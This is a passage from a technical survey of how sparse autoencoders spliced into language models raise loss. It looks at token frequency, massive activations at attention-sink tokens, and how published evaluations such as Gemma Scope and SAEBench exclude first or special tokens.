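To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose the gap has a mean of 0.1 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5 for every token in the vocabulary. The standard error is 0.22 nats for a token seen five times and 0.007 for one seen 5,000 times. Among 10,000 tokens seen five times each, the top 20 would have average gaps above about 0.74 nats if the averages were roughly Gaussian, and the bottom 20 would be below −0.54. A list of the tokens with the largest average gaps would contain only rare ones, even though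 rare and common tokens have the same true mean.

KL doesn't depend on which token came next, so the token attached to each gap is most naturally the one the model had just read. Gurnee's near-zero correlation therefore suggests that predictions made from rare tokens are not especially damaged, but it leaves open whether splicing makes rare tokens harder to predict.

The other reason is that the gap is the KL caused by the SAE minus the KL caused by random errors of equal size. Suppose the SAE causes a KL of 0.10 nats at a common token and 0.16 at a rare one, while random errors cause 0.04 and 0.10. The gap is 0.06 both times, although the SAE does 60% more damage at the rare token. Subtraction also doesn't fully correct for how sensitive a prediction is to errors. If one prediction reacts three times as strongly as another to every error, its gap is three times as large too. Some of the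 agreement between layers could come from sensitive predictions rather than from tokens that are hard for SAEs to represent.

The random baseline is disputed. Gurnee noted that the model might ignore some directions in activation space, so part of each random error would have no effect. For small errors, KL grows roughly with the square of the error. If SAE errors fell entirely within the directions the model uses, it would have to ignore between 55% and 78% of all directions for this to fully explain the ratios of 2.2 to 4.5. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activation vectors and found that the excess damage disappeared. Whether the gap exists therefore depends on the baseline, and the ranking of tokens may too.

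### Reconstruction error falls with frequency

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured squared reconstruction error instead of the KL gap in Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, the same family that Gurnee tested. At layers 5, 8 and 11, the error was clearly lower for tokens more common in OpenWebText, and the SAE also used fewer features for them. The pattern was weaker for pairs of tokens, probably because even a rare pair often consists of common tokens.

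Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to training, which minimizes the average squared error and so gives common inputs the most influence. If two features reduce the error by the same amount each time they are used, one for a token that makes up a thousandth of the text reduces the total error 1,000 times as much as one for a token that makes up a millionth. With a limited number of features, the SAE nearly memorizes the common tokens, while less common tokens with similar meanings share features. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

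In these tests, the text consisted only of a BOS token and the token or pair being tested. Without other context, the token's identity mattered more to the activation than it would in ordinary text. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that the result still applies to ordinary prompts, because activations there remain similar to those of the last token on its own, even in later layers.

They then gave the SAE a lookup table t, with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

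x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + t(current token)

The SAE no longer needs features to reconstruct the token itself, so it can use them for context. In Pythia-1.4B, this lowered the average loss increase at all three layers tested. The table gives the increase as a percentage of the original model's loss. Both kinds of SAE had 50 active features and were trained on only 70 million tokens.

| Layer | Standard SAE | With lookup table |
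|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The SAE's errors in representing the current token therefore seem to affect the loss. The averages don't show whether rare tokens benefited most, since the table also freed features that could improve the reconstruction at every token.

### SAEs trained for rare concepts

A concept can be rare even when the words for it are common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) adapted SAEs to subjects that appear only occasionally in ordinary training text. They started with a 16,384-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2B. They used a small sample of physics papers as a query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, then continued training the SAE on that text. For comparison, they trained another copy of the SAE further on all of OpenWebText.

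On 4.8 million tokens from physics papers, splicing in the specialized SAE gave a lower loss than splicing in the general one at a similar number of active features. The advantage also appeared on 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions. Searching for training text by meaning worked well on both test sets, but searching by shared words did worse on the questions and instructions. An experiment with toxic text gave similar results.

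Muhamed and colleagues also checked which tokens each feature makes more likely by projecting its direction onto the vocabulary and taking the ten highest-scoring tokens. The specialized SAE's features covered many more of the rare tokens in the physics papers, often technical terms. This check concerns tokens the model might predict, which Gurnee's frequency test doesn't cover. But Muhamed and colleagues measured the loss only as an average over the test text, so the gain could have come from rare technical terms or from common words such as "field" and "state" used in their physical senses.

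They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. If L_i is the SAE's training loss on example i and N is the number of examples in a batch, the tilted loss is

L(τ) = (1/τ) × log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(τ L_i) )

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when τ is near zero and approaches the largest loss in the batch as τ grows. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2. The tilted loss is 3.67 at τ = 1 and 4.86 at τ = 10, so the worst example has by far the most influence. Training with a large τ improved the detection of rare concepts but left the spliced loss about the same. The mean loss could stay the same if rare examples improved at the expense of common ones, but only a breakdown by token could confirm this.

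### Whether the results conflict

| | What is rare | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee | A token in running text | Damage beyond that of a random error | No correlation with frequency |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | A token or pair on its own | Squared reconstruction error | Higher for rare tokens |
| Muhamed and colleagues | A subject in the training text | Average loss after splicing | Lower after specialized training |

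The physics result is compatible with either of the others, because a text on an unusual subject still consists mostly of common tokens. Gurnee's result is harder to reconcile with Dooms and Wilhelm's. Gurnee found a larger gap where the reconstruction was worse, so if rare tokens had larger errors in running text, their gaps should also be somewhat larger.

The most likely explanation is that a token's vector in the middle of a text also carries information about the preceding words. A rare token on its own is an unfamiliar input to the SAE, but the SAE's failure to reconstruct this context may account for most of the error. The KL also reflects errors at all the other replaced tokens, which would weaken any relationship with the last token's frequency. If this is right, rare tokens are harder to reconstruct, but their rarity explains little of the variation in KL.

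### Predicting the error at each token

For each SAE, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the squared error at each token from the activation vector. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and about 247,000 activation vectors, all from after position 200 to reduce the effect of position. In most layers, the formula explained 80% to 95% of the variance in squared error on new tokens, but it explained less in the first few and last few layers.

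They suggest that this works because much of the error consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose these features have perpendicular directions y_i, and each is either absent or present with a fixed strength s_i. The squared error is then the sum of s_i² over the unlearned features that are present. The linear formula a · x, with weight vector a = Σ s_i y_i, equals this sum because each of those features contributes s_i × s_i.

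Token identity was a much worse predictor than the activation vector, except in the first few layers, where it was better. The length of the vector, the number of active features and the model's own loss were also worse predictors. A token's frequency depends only on which token it is, so frequency can't explain more of the variation than identity does. In the middle and later layers of these models, most of what makes a token hard to reconstruct must come from its context.

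A larger SAE has lower error than a smaller one, but its error is highest on mostly the same tokens. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well when the two differed more in size.

Engels and colleagues also split each error vector into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. They added one part at a time back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Each part removed a share of the loss increase roughly in proportion to its size, perhaps slightly more for the predictable part. These shares are averages over all tokens, so they don't show that the loss rises more at tokens with larger errors. It may not, since Anders and Bloom found no clear relationship between a prompt's reconstruction error and its loss increase on the Children's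 Book Test.

### What the newest figures leave out

Work from 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much damage comes from errors at a small group of replaced tokens. The "bypass" SAEs of Delisle and Tan, which leave the PC1 component unchanged, cut the error by a much larger proportion at tokens with very long activation vectors than at ordinary tokens. Suppose the damage from each group of tokens falls in proportion to its squared error outside PC1. If L is the share of the original loss increase that came from the long-vector tokens, then

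fall in loss increase = L × (error reduction at long-vector tokens) + (1 − L) × (error reduction at ordinary tokens)

The last column below gives L, calculated from their measurements.

| Model | Share of tokens with long vectors | Error reduction, long vectors | Error reduction, ordinary tokens | Fall in loss increase | Estimated L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 57% | 2% | 8% | 12% |
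| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 61% | 1% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 88% | 15% | 44% | 39% |

On this estimate, fewer than 2% of replaced tokens cause about two-fifths of the loss increase in Qwen. The estimate assumes proportionality, which is doubtful because normalization shrinks the effect of errors in long vectors and bypass also removes the small error along PC1. It also describes only where the damage starts, and attention could spread that damage over many predictions.

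Comparable figures for the predictions themselves seem not to exist from 2025 or 2026. Delisle and Tan report only mean loss increases, which range from 0.080 to 0.238 nats across nine models. Guo and colleagues recommend the median and 95th percentile for the ordinary loss, but no one appears to have published these for the per-token changes in loss when an SAE is spliced into a recent model. The share of the total increase that comes from the worst 1% of tokens also appears to be unpublished, even for GPT-2.

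Existing methods could measure these, given more text than some evaluations use. Delisle and Tan scored about 18,000 predictions per model, so the worst 0.1% would be about 18 tokens, compared with 2,000 in Gurnee's sample. To settle the question of rarity, an evaluator would have to group the deltas twice, once by the frequency of the token just read and once by the frequency of the token that came next.

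## Experiments that change which tokens are replaced or trained on

A full splice can't show which replaced vector caused the extra loss at a given token, so some experiments replace only certain vectors. Others leave the longest vectors out of the SAE's training or let part of each vector bypass the SAE.

### One replaced token

When Gurnee replaced every vector in GPT-2 small, the SAE's errors did more damage than random errors of the same size. One possible reason was that the SAE's errors at different tokens resemble one another, while the random errors are independent. Suppose n replaced tokens each shift a prediction by the same amount, and the shifts have an average correlation of ρ. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows with the square of the total, so it exceeds the KL from independent shifts by a factor of

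1 + ρ(n − 1)

With 20 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, within the range of 2.2 to 4.5 that Gurnee found. So each SAE error may be no worse on its own than a random one.

Gurnee tested whether correlations between errors at different tokens explain the effect by replacing only token 32, so that there were no other errors to correlate with. The KL was lower than in the full splice, but the SAE's error still caused more than twice as much KL as a random error. This held at every layer for the prediction at token 32, and at every layer but one for the prediction at token 33. Correlated errors therefore can't be the main explanation.

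The exception was layer 11, GPT-2 small's last layer. The SAE there replaces the vector just before the layer runs, so the error can reach token 33 through only one attention layer, compared with ten for an error at layer 2.

However, later tokens attend much more to the first token than to an ordinary token like token 32, so this test doesn't show how an error at the first token would spread.

### Training without the longest vectors

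Delisle and Tan provide the strongest evidence on that question by changing what the SAE is trained on. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layer of each model, using 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each text had at most 128 tokens. The SAEs had four times as many features as the activations have dimensions, which gives 3,072 features for GPT-2.

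For one group of SAEs, they dropped every training activation that was more than ten times as far from the mean as the median activation. This norm filter removes the massive activations and keeps ordinary tokens. At evaluation, they spliced the SAEs in at all tokens, including the kind the filter removes. The results below average three SAEs of each type on the same 64 texts. The FVU covers only tokens below the norm cutoff, while the loss covers all predictions.

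| Model | FVU at ordinary tokens, standard | FVU at ordinary tokens, filtered | Spliced loss, standard | Spliced loss, filtered | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0944 | 0.0930 | 4.114 | 5.320 | 1.205 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1287 | 0.1282 | 3.196 | 3.504 | 0.308 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0135 | 0.0167 | 2.505 | 2.866 | 0.362 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1739 | 0.1716 | 3.042 | 3.769 | 0.727 |

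In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the filtered SAEs reconstruct ordinary tokens slightly better than the standard ones, so the higher loss must come from the few vectors that the filter removed. Qwen is less clear because its filtered SAEs also have 23% more error at ordinary tokens. But a standard Qwen SAE raises the loss by only about 0.12 nats in total, though this was measured on a different set of texts. If the loss increase is proportional to the error, 23% more error would add about 0.03 nats, less than a tenth of the difference in loss between the filtered and standard SAEs.

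These are averages over all predictions, so they don't show directly at which scored positions the loss rises. In GPT-2, though, the size of the increase narrows it down, as in the test that averaged out PC1. With about 71 predictions per text, the total loss rises by about 86 nats per text, far more than the prediction from the first token alone could account for. Even if the loss on that prediction rose by 11 nats, the loss on the others would have risen by more than 1 nat each on average.

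The same argument works for Gemma, where the extra loss is about 52 nats per text and the BOS token has most of the massive activations. It's weaker for Qwen and fails for Pythia, where the predictions made from the roughly two long-vector tokens per text could just barely account for the extra 22 nats.

### How far the filtered SAEs turn the first vector

If the first token's vector affects later tokens through its direction rather than its length, an SAE should do this much damage only if it rotates the vector by a large angle. One can estimate that angle from the published FVU figures.

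On all tokens, the filtered GPT-2 SAEs have a total FVU of 3.53 and an FVU outside PC1 of 76.9. The directions outside PC1 hold about 3.2% of the variance, so the error splits like this, in units of the total variance:

error outside PC1 = 76.9 × 0.032 ≈ 2.45

error along PC1 = 3.53 − 2.45 ≈ 1.08

Nearly all of this error is at first tokens, which also account for nearly all of the variance. In units of the first token's distance from the mean, the error is about 1.6 perpendicular to PC1 and about 1.05 along it. Depending on the sign of the error along PC1, the reconstruction's component in that direction is either close to zero, which means the vector has turned by about 90 degrees, or about 2, which means it has turned by almost 40 degrees.

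The same calculation gives typical turns of about 15 degrees in Pythia and 30 in Qwen, where the loss rose less. A standard GPT-2 SAE turns the first vector by about 1 degree at most. These estimates treat all long vectors in a model as alike, which is a good approximation for GPT-2 and a rougher one for Pythia and Qwen.

The filtered SAEs probably fail because, before the TopK rule applies, a feature's value grows in proportion to the length of the input vector. A vector many times longer than any in training therefore gives very large values to 64 features that point only slightly towards it. The decoder then adds up the directions of these features, which were not trained to represent this vector, and most of the result points elsewhere.

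### Letting PC1 skip the SAE

The bypass SAEs of Delisle and Tan take the opposite approach and make the massive component almost impossible to get wrong. In full, the method is:

1. Compute the mean activation μ over the training tokens, and the direction of PC1 from a sample of them.
2. For each activation x, subtract μ and then remove the component along PC1.
3. Train the SAE to reconstruct what remains.
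4. When splicing, add the mean and the original PC1 component back to the SAE's output.

The vector that goes back into the model is

x̂ = μ + b_dec + W_dec f + P(x − μ)

where P keeps only the component along PC1. The restored component is exact, but the decoder's own output can still have a small part along PC1, because nothing removes it.

The table gives the results for one standard and one bypass SAE per model, on 256 texts. These texts differ from those in the filtering test, so the two sets of losses aren't comparable.

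| Model | PC1's share of variance | Loss increase, standard (nats) | Loss increase, bypass (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
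| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |

In eight of the nine models, about 90% or more of the loss increase remains. PC1's share of the variance is a poor predictor of the reduction. Llama and GPT-2 have almost the same share, but the reduction in Llama is less than half that in GPT-2.

The smaller gains are also uncertain because Delisle and Tan give no intervals for them. The 64-text comparison repeats the test with three SAEs of each type. Bypass lowered the loss by 0.043 nats in Qwen, 0.011 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.007 in Gemma-2-2B, close to the reductions in the table. In GPT-2, it lowered the loss by only 0.0001 nats.

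Bypass also has a small advantage because it stores the PC1 component as an extra number alongside its 64 features. With 63 features plus PC1, the loss was still 0.039 nats lower than standard in Qwen and 0.012 lower in Pythia-1.4B, but 0.002 higher in GPT-2. On this evidence, the Qwen result is reliable, but the 8.3% reduction in GPT-2 may be noise.

A separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B compared layers. Bypass lowered the loss by 0.011 nats at layer 3 and 0.006 at layer 12, where PC1 explained more than 90% of the variance. At the last layer, where PC1 explained 11%, bypass lowered the loss by 0.002 nats.

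### Where the bypass gain comes from

Bypass could help by removing the error along PC1 and by freeing features that the SAE would otherwise use to reconstruct PC1. Delisle and Tan think the improvement in reconstruction comes from the freed features. They counted the active features that point at least partly along PC1, separately for tokens with very long vectors and for ordinary tokens. The last column below gives the long-vector tokens' share of the total reduction in error outside PC1.

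| Model | Share of tokens with long vectors | PC1-aligned features active, long vectors | PC1-aligned features active, ordinary tokens | Long-vector tokens' share of the error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 63.1 | 2.9 | 15.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 62.9 | 1.3 | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 63.2 | 26.9 | 66.8% |

At a long-vector token, then, about 63 of the 64 active features help to reconstruct a single direction, which leaves almost none for anything specific to the text. However, the threshold for counting a feature as "aligned" is low, since the squared cosine of its angle with PC1 only has to be at least 0.01, which allows angles of up to 84 degrees.

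One feature pointing exactly along PC1 would do the same job, but TopK training has no reason to prefer it. The rule limits how many features are active and not how large their values are. Take two features whose directions lie 80 degrees from PC1, on opposite sides of it. To produce a vector of length 3,000 along PC1, each needs a value of

3,000 / (2 cos 80°) ≈ 8,640

Their perpendicular parts, each about 8,510 long, cancel exactly, but a 1% error in one value leaves a perpendicular error of about 85. So even a reconstruction that is perfect in principle can be sensitive to small errors in these values.

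In Qwen, unlike in the other two models, about 27 of the 64 features active at ordinary tokens also point partly along PC1. Bypass frees many of these features too, which probably explains part of Qwen's unusually large gain.

Whitening, a third training method, helps separate the two explanations. It rescales the activations before training so that the directions with the most variance no longer dominate the error that the SAE minimizes. In Qwen, whitening lowered the spliced loss by 0.040 nats compared with a standard SAE, almost as much as bypass, even though the total FVU rose to 2.4 times the standard value. The error outside PC1 fell by 39%. So the Qwen gain doesn't require an exact PC1 component, and better reconstruction of everything else seems to matter more. In GPT-2, however, whitening raised the loss by 0.022 nats.

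### Small errors and the first prediction

The filtering test shows what happens when the SAE reconstructs the first vector badly. Standard SAEs make much smaller errors on that vector, and these may affect different predictions. Delisle and Tan's tests, which removed one feature at a time from a spliced reconstruction, provide some evidence on this.

In GPT-2, removing one of the 50 most damaging features raised the loss by 0.097 nats on average, and most of these features pointed partly along PC1. Removing only the part of a feature's contribution perpendicular to PC1 had 97.5% of this effect, while removing only the part along PC1 had about 1%. This fits the prediction that, because of normalization, changing a massive activation's direction matters more than changing its length.

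The result is different when the massive component is removed entirely. Removing all of the top 50 features from a Qwen SAE at once raised the loss by 5.65 nats. Removing only the parts of those features along PC1 raised it by 4.43 nats, and removing only the parts perpendicular to it raised the loss by 1.98 nats.

Another test by Delisle and Tan suggests that the choice of scored positions affects which features rank highest. They trained each SAE several times from different random starting points and checked which features recurred. Features that point partly along PC1 almost never recurred. When they ranked GPT-2's features by the loss over all predictions, 5.5% of the top 50 recurred in another SAE. When they left the first position out of the loss, this rose to 70% with the same SAEs.

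The likely reason is that most of the PC1-aligned features dropped out of the top 50. If removing them had mainly damaged later predictions through the attention sink, leaving out the first prediction would hardly have changed their rank. Removing them must therefore mainly damage the prediction made at the first token. This is possible because 0.097 nats over about 70 predictions is about 7 nats per text, and the loss on one prediction can rise by that much.

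This supports reading Gao and colleagues' result, that the loss is worse at the first position, as being about the position where the loss is measured. It also suggests that where the damage occurs depends on the size of the error. In GPT-2, rotating the first vector slightly mostly affects the prediction made at that position, while rotating it by 40 degrees or more affects predictions throughout the text. The evidence for small errors is indirect because it comes from a change in a ranking, not from the loss measured at each position.

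### Replacing everything except the outliers

A direct test would be to replace only the first token's activation with its reconstruction, then every activation except the first, and compare the loss at each scored position. No one appears to have published this test. In a similar experiment, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of an early MLP layer, which raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 10.91 nats. Restoring the component at the middle layer reduced the loss only to 10.82, presumably because the layers in between had already run without it. They also tried removing the component at only the first position and at only later positions, but their published table covers only removal at all positions.

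The nearest test with an actual SAE comes from *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), which addressed a different question. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues spliced SAEs trained on a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model further trained from it. The SAEs worked well on most tokens but failed on fewer than 1% of activations, those with unusually long vectors. These activations caused "cascading errors" in the spliced loss, so the researchers excluded them from the main results.

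The excluded tokens are mostly attention sinks. In Mistral-7B, 63% were BOS tokens, 26% were the first newline and 11% were paragraph symbols. In the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, 29% were BOS tokens and the rest were within the first ten positions.

For two chat models, there are results both with and without these outliers, on ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Outliers' share of tokens | Loss increase without outliers (nats) | Loss increase with outliers (nats) |
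|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model | 0.17% | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 0.17% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 0.22% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 0.22% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Kissane and colleagues don't specify whether the excluded tokens kept their original vectors or were only left out of the average loss. For Qwen, the second option is implausible, because if the other predictions were the same in both cases, the excluded tokens alone would have to account for the extra 0.46 nats, or about 270 nats per excluded token. Guessing uniformly over Qwen's vocabulary gives a loss of about 12 nats. The excluded tokens therefore most likely kept their original vectors, and the comparison is close to a test that replaces everything except the sinks.

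On that reading, about two-thirds of the base SAE's loss increase in Qwen came from replacing fewer than two tokens in a thousand. But the chat model's own SAE, which had those vectors in its training data, raised the loss by 0.43 nats whether or not those tokens were replaced. The same contrast appears in Mistral but is smaller. Errors at sinks seem to raise the loss a lot when the SAE has never learned to reconstruct that model's sinks, but very little otherwise.

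A small amount of further training also reduced the damage. After training on 2.5 million activations from the Qwen chat model, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.39 nats with the outliers included, down from 0.70. For Mistral, training on 5 million activations reduced the increase from 0.14 to 0.11 nats.

Outliers don't explain every failure of this kind. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* describes the same instability and excludes 0.24% of activations in Gemma-2b and 0.7% in Mistral-7B. Even so, an SAE that raised the base Gemma model's loss by 0.51 nats raised the loss of a version fine-tuned on Python code by 4.21 nats. Fine-tuning had also changed Gemma's ordinary activations, which had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67 with those of the base model. In Mistral, where the similarity was 0.96, the SAE raised the loss by 0.15 nats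 in the base model and 0.16 in the fine-tuned one.

Kissane and colleagues also had the Mistral chat model reply to about 50 instructions, always choosing the most probable next token. They then spliced in an SAE only at the reply or only at the user's prompt, again leaving out the outliers. The chat model's own SAE raised the loss on the reply by 0.30 nats, from a baseline of 0.16, but lowered the loss on the prompt by 0.08 nats, from a baseline of 3.25.

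The prompt and the reply differ in more than position. The reply consists of the tokens the model ranked most likely, so almost any disturbance makes them less likely. The model's chat training didn't include predicting prompts, and an error there can lower the loss as easily as raise it. Each run also scored only the part of the text where the SAE had replaced the vectors. Replacing the prompt and scoring the reply would have measured how much the errors raise the loss on tokens after the replaced part.

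## Which tokens published evaluations leave out

Many SAE papers leave out some tokens, usually the first one or a group that includes it, and mention this only in passing. Leaving out about two tokens in every thousand removed two-thirds of the loss increase that Kissane and colleagues measured in a Qwen chat model. "Excluding the first token" can mean at least four different things, and they affect the reported loss differently.

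### Four ways to exclude the first token

- **Training:** Researchers leave the first token out of the SAE's training data, so the SAE never learns to reconstruct its vector.
- **Scoring:** They replace the first token's vector as usual but leave the prediction made from it out of the average.
- **Splicing:** They keep the first token's original vector and replace only the others.
- **Rescaling:** They scale every vector to the same length before training, so that very long vectors don't dominate the error. When splicing, they scale the reconstructions back up.

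Take a text that consists of a BOS token and "Rain fell all night", which gives four predictions to score. An evaluator splices in three SAEs, with these invented results:

- The *all-token* SAE trained on every token. It raises the loss by 0.36 nats at "Rain", which the model predicts from the BOS token, and by 0.12 at each later word.
- The *no-BOS* SAE trained without first tokens. It reconstructs the BOS vector so badly that it disturbs attention throughout the text. The loss rises by 4.00 nats at "Rain" and by 1.20 at each later word. But this SAE is slightly better at ordinary tokens, so if the BOS token keeps its original vector, the later increases are only 0.08.
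- The *rescaled* SAE trained on every token after rescaling. It raises the loss by 1.20 nats at "Rain" and by 0.12 at each later word.

For the all-token and rescaled SAEs, keeping the original BOS vector doesn't change how much the loss rises at later words. The table gives the mean increase under each kind of evaluation.

| SAE | Replace and score everything | Replace everything, skip "Rain" | Keep BOS vector, score everything | Keep BOS vector, skip "Rain" |
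|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-token | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| No-BOS | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Rescaled | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The no-BOS SAE is either ten times worse than the all-token SAE or a third better. Skipping "Rain" barely changes this, because attention also carries the damage to later words. But for the rescaled SAE, skipping "Rain" hides all of the extra damage.

Keeping the BOS vector also guarantees that the loss increase at "Rain" is zero, since that prediction depends on no other vector. This is why the all-token SAE scores 0.09 in one column and 0.12 in the next. In a text of 1,024 tokens, neither that zero nor an increase of 4 nats at a single word would change the average much, but an increase of 1.20 nats at every later word still would.

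Some evaluators rescale vectors only when they compute the FVU. This gives every token a similar weight in the FVU and doesn't change the spliced loss.

Masking special tokens in the loss is ambiguous too. It can mean skipping predictions of special tokens or skipping predictions made from them. Only the second excludes the loss on the first word, "Rain", because the model predicts that word from the BOS token, which is never itself predicted. Lieberum and colleagues masked special tokens "when aggregating the results", which could mean either.

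### What published work does

The table covers some evaluations and the main public SAE releases, including *Qwen-Scope* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team, which provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. "Unclear" means that the published descriptions cited here don't settle the point.

| Work | Left out of training | Left out of the results | Unscored tokens still replaced? | Tokens per text |
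|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues (Gemma Scope) | BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens | Special tokens | Unclear | 1,024 in scoring |
| McDougall and colleagues (Gemma Scope 2) | Start, end and padding tokens | Special tokens | Unclear | 1,024 in scoring |
| He and colleagues (Llama Scope) | Start, end and padding tokens | Unclear | Unclear | 1,024 in training |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Extremely long vectors, cutoff unpublished | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
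| Gao and colleagues (GPT-2) | Nothing, but every vector rescaled | Nothing | Does not apply | 64 |
| Karvonen and colleagues (SAEBench) | Unclear | BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens | Unclear | 1,024 in training, 128 in scoring |
| Engels and colleagues | Does not apply (existing SAEs) | First 200 positions | Unclear | More than 200 |
| Delisle and Tan (standard SAEs) | Padding | Padding | Does not apply | At most 128 |

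The training entries for Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope are based on Delisle and Tan, who describe how each release selects tokens. Engels and colleagues left out tokens for a different reason. They wanted to reduce the effect of position on reconstruction error, so they also dropped many ordinary tokens.

The column on replacement is the least settled, although it made the largest difference in the example. When a paper doesn't specify how its evaluation handles replacement, readers may be able to find out from the code. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs with the open-source library dictionary_learning, and SAELens is another common choice. Many papers may follow a default setting in such a library without mentioning it.

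Karvonen and colleagues mask special tokens in all SAEBench evaluations because some existing SAEs, such as Gemma Scope's, didn't train on them. One release's training decision therefore affects how every other SAE is scored on SAEBench, which Chanin calls the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Masking makes the comparison fair between SAEs trained with and without special tokens only if the masked tokens also keep their original vectors. Otherwise, an SAE trained without BOS could still score worse at every later token, like the no-BOS SAE in the example.

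SAEBench's "loss recovered" score depends on whether the evaluator zeroes the BOS token's vector, because the score uses the loss with zeroed activations as its reference point, and that loss can be much higher when the BOS vector is zeroed too. Suppose the original loss is 3 nats and splicing raises it by 0.1. If zeroing every vector gives a loss of 12, the score is 98.9%. If zeroing every vector except the BOS token's gives a loss of 8, the score is 98.0%. The same increase in loss takes 1.1 percentage points off the score in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

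Two other SAEBench tests remove chosen features from the SAE. In these, Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the original reconstruction error back to the edited vector, because, they say, the error may be large and destabilizing. Without an edit, this returns exactly the original vector, which amounts to keeping the original at every token.

On the SAEBench website, Karvonen and colleagues compare Gemma Scope with SAEs they trained themselves. They warn that the two aren't directly comparable because the training text, amount of training and context length differ. A difference in how the SAEs treat the BOS token would be another reason for caution.

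### Whether dropping the first token is enough

The surveyed evaluations use different rules to exclude tokens. Gemma Scope and SAEBench exclude them by type, Engels and colleagues by position, and *Qwen-Scope* by the length of the activation vector. If the purpose is to remove massive activations, each rule can miss some.

Delisle and Tan tested excluding tokens by position and by type, using up to 128 texts of at most 128 tokens each. They measured the share of variance along the first principal component, which they refitted after each exclusion.

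| Model | All tokens | First position left out | Special tokens also left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token of each text is enough in GPT-2, and in Llama if the text starts with a BOS token. It changes very little in Pythia-160M and Qwen-2.5-7B. Results were similar for texts of up to 512 tokens, where the first principal component held 3.9% of the variance in GPT-2, 87.1% in Pythia-160M and 99.6% in Qwen-2.5-7B after the first position was left out.

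Excluding first positions has a larger effect in Qwen than the percentages suggest. With all tokens included, the variance along PC1 is about 770 times the variance in all other directions combined. Without first positions, it's still about 310 times as large. First tokens therefore account for roughly 60% of the variance along PC1, but the rest is enough to dominate any average. The long vectors that cause this variance occur at only 1.9% of tokens in Qwen and 1.4% in GPT-2, where there is about one per text. If the texts are about the same length for both models, Qwen has roughly one additional long vector for every three texts.

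Gemma's results look odd because excluding the first position barely helps, while excluding special tokens does help. In the 512-token test, excluding the first position had no effect. This is likely because Delisle and Tan define the first position as the first slot in the data array. If the software adds padding before shorter texts, that slot holds padding and the BOS token comes later, so excluding the first position leaves the BOS token in the evaluation.

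Without a BOS token, no single direction dominates in Gemma-2-2B, while in Llama the massive activations move to other tokens. Whether the input includes a BOS token can therefore matter more than whether the evaluation excludes that token afterwards.

Excluding tokens by type can miss the attention sink. Masking special tokens removes it from the results for Gemma, but not for Pythia and Qwen models, which have no BOS token by default.

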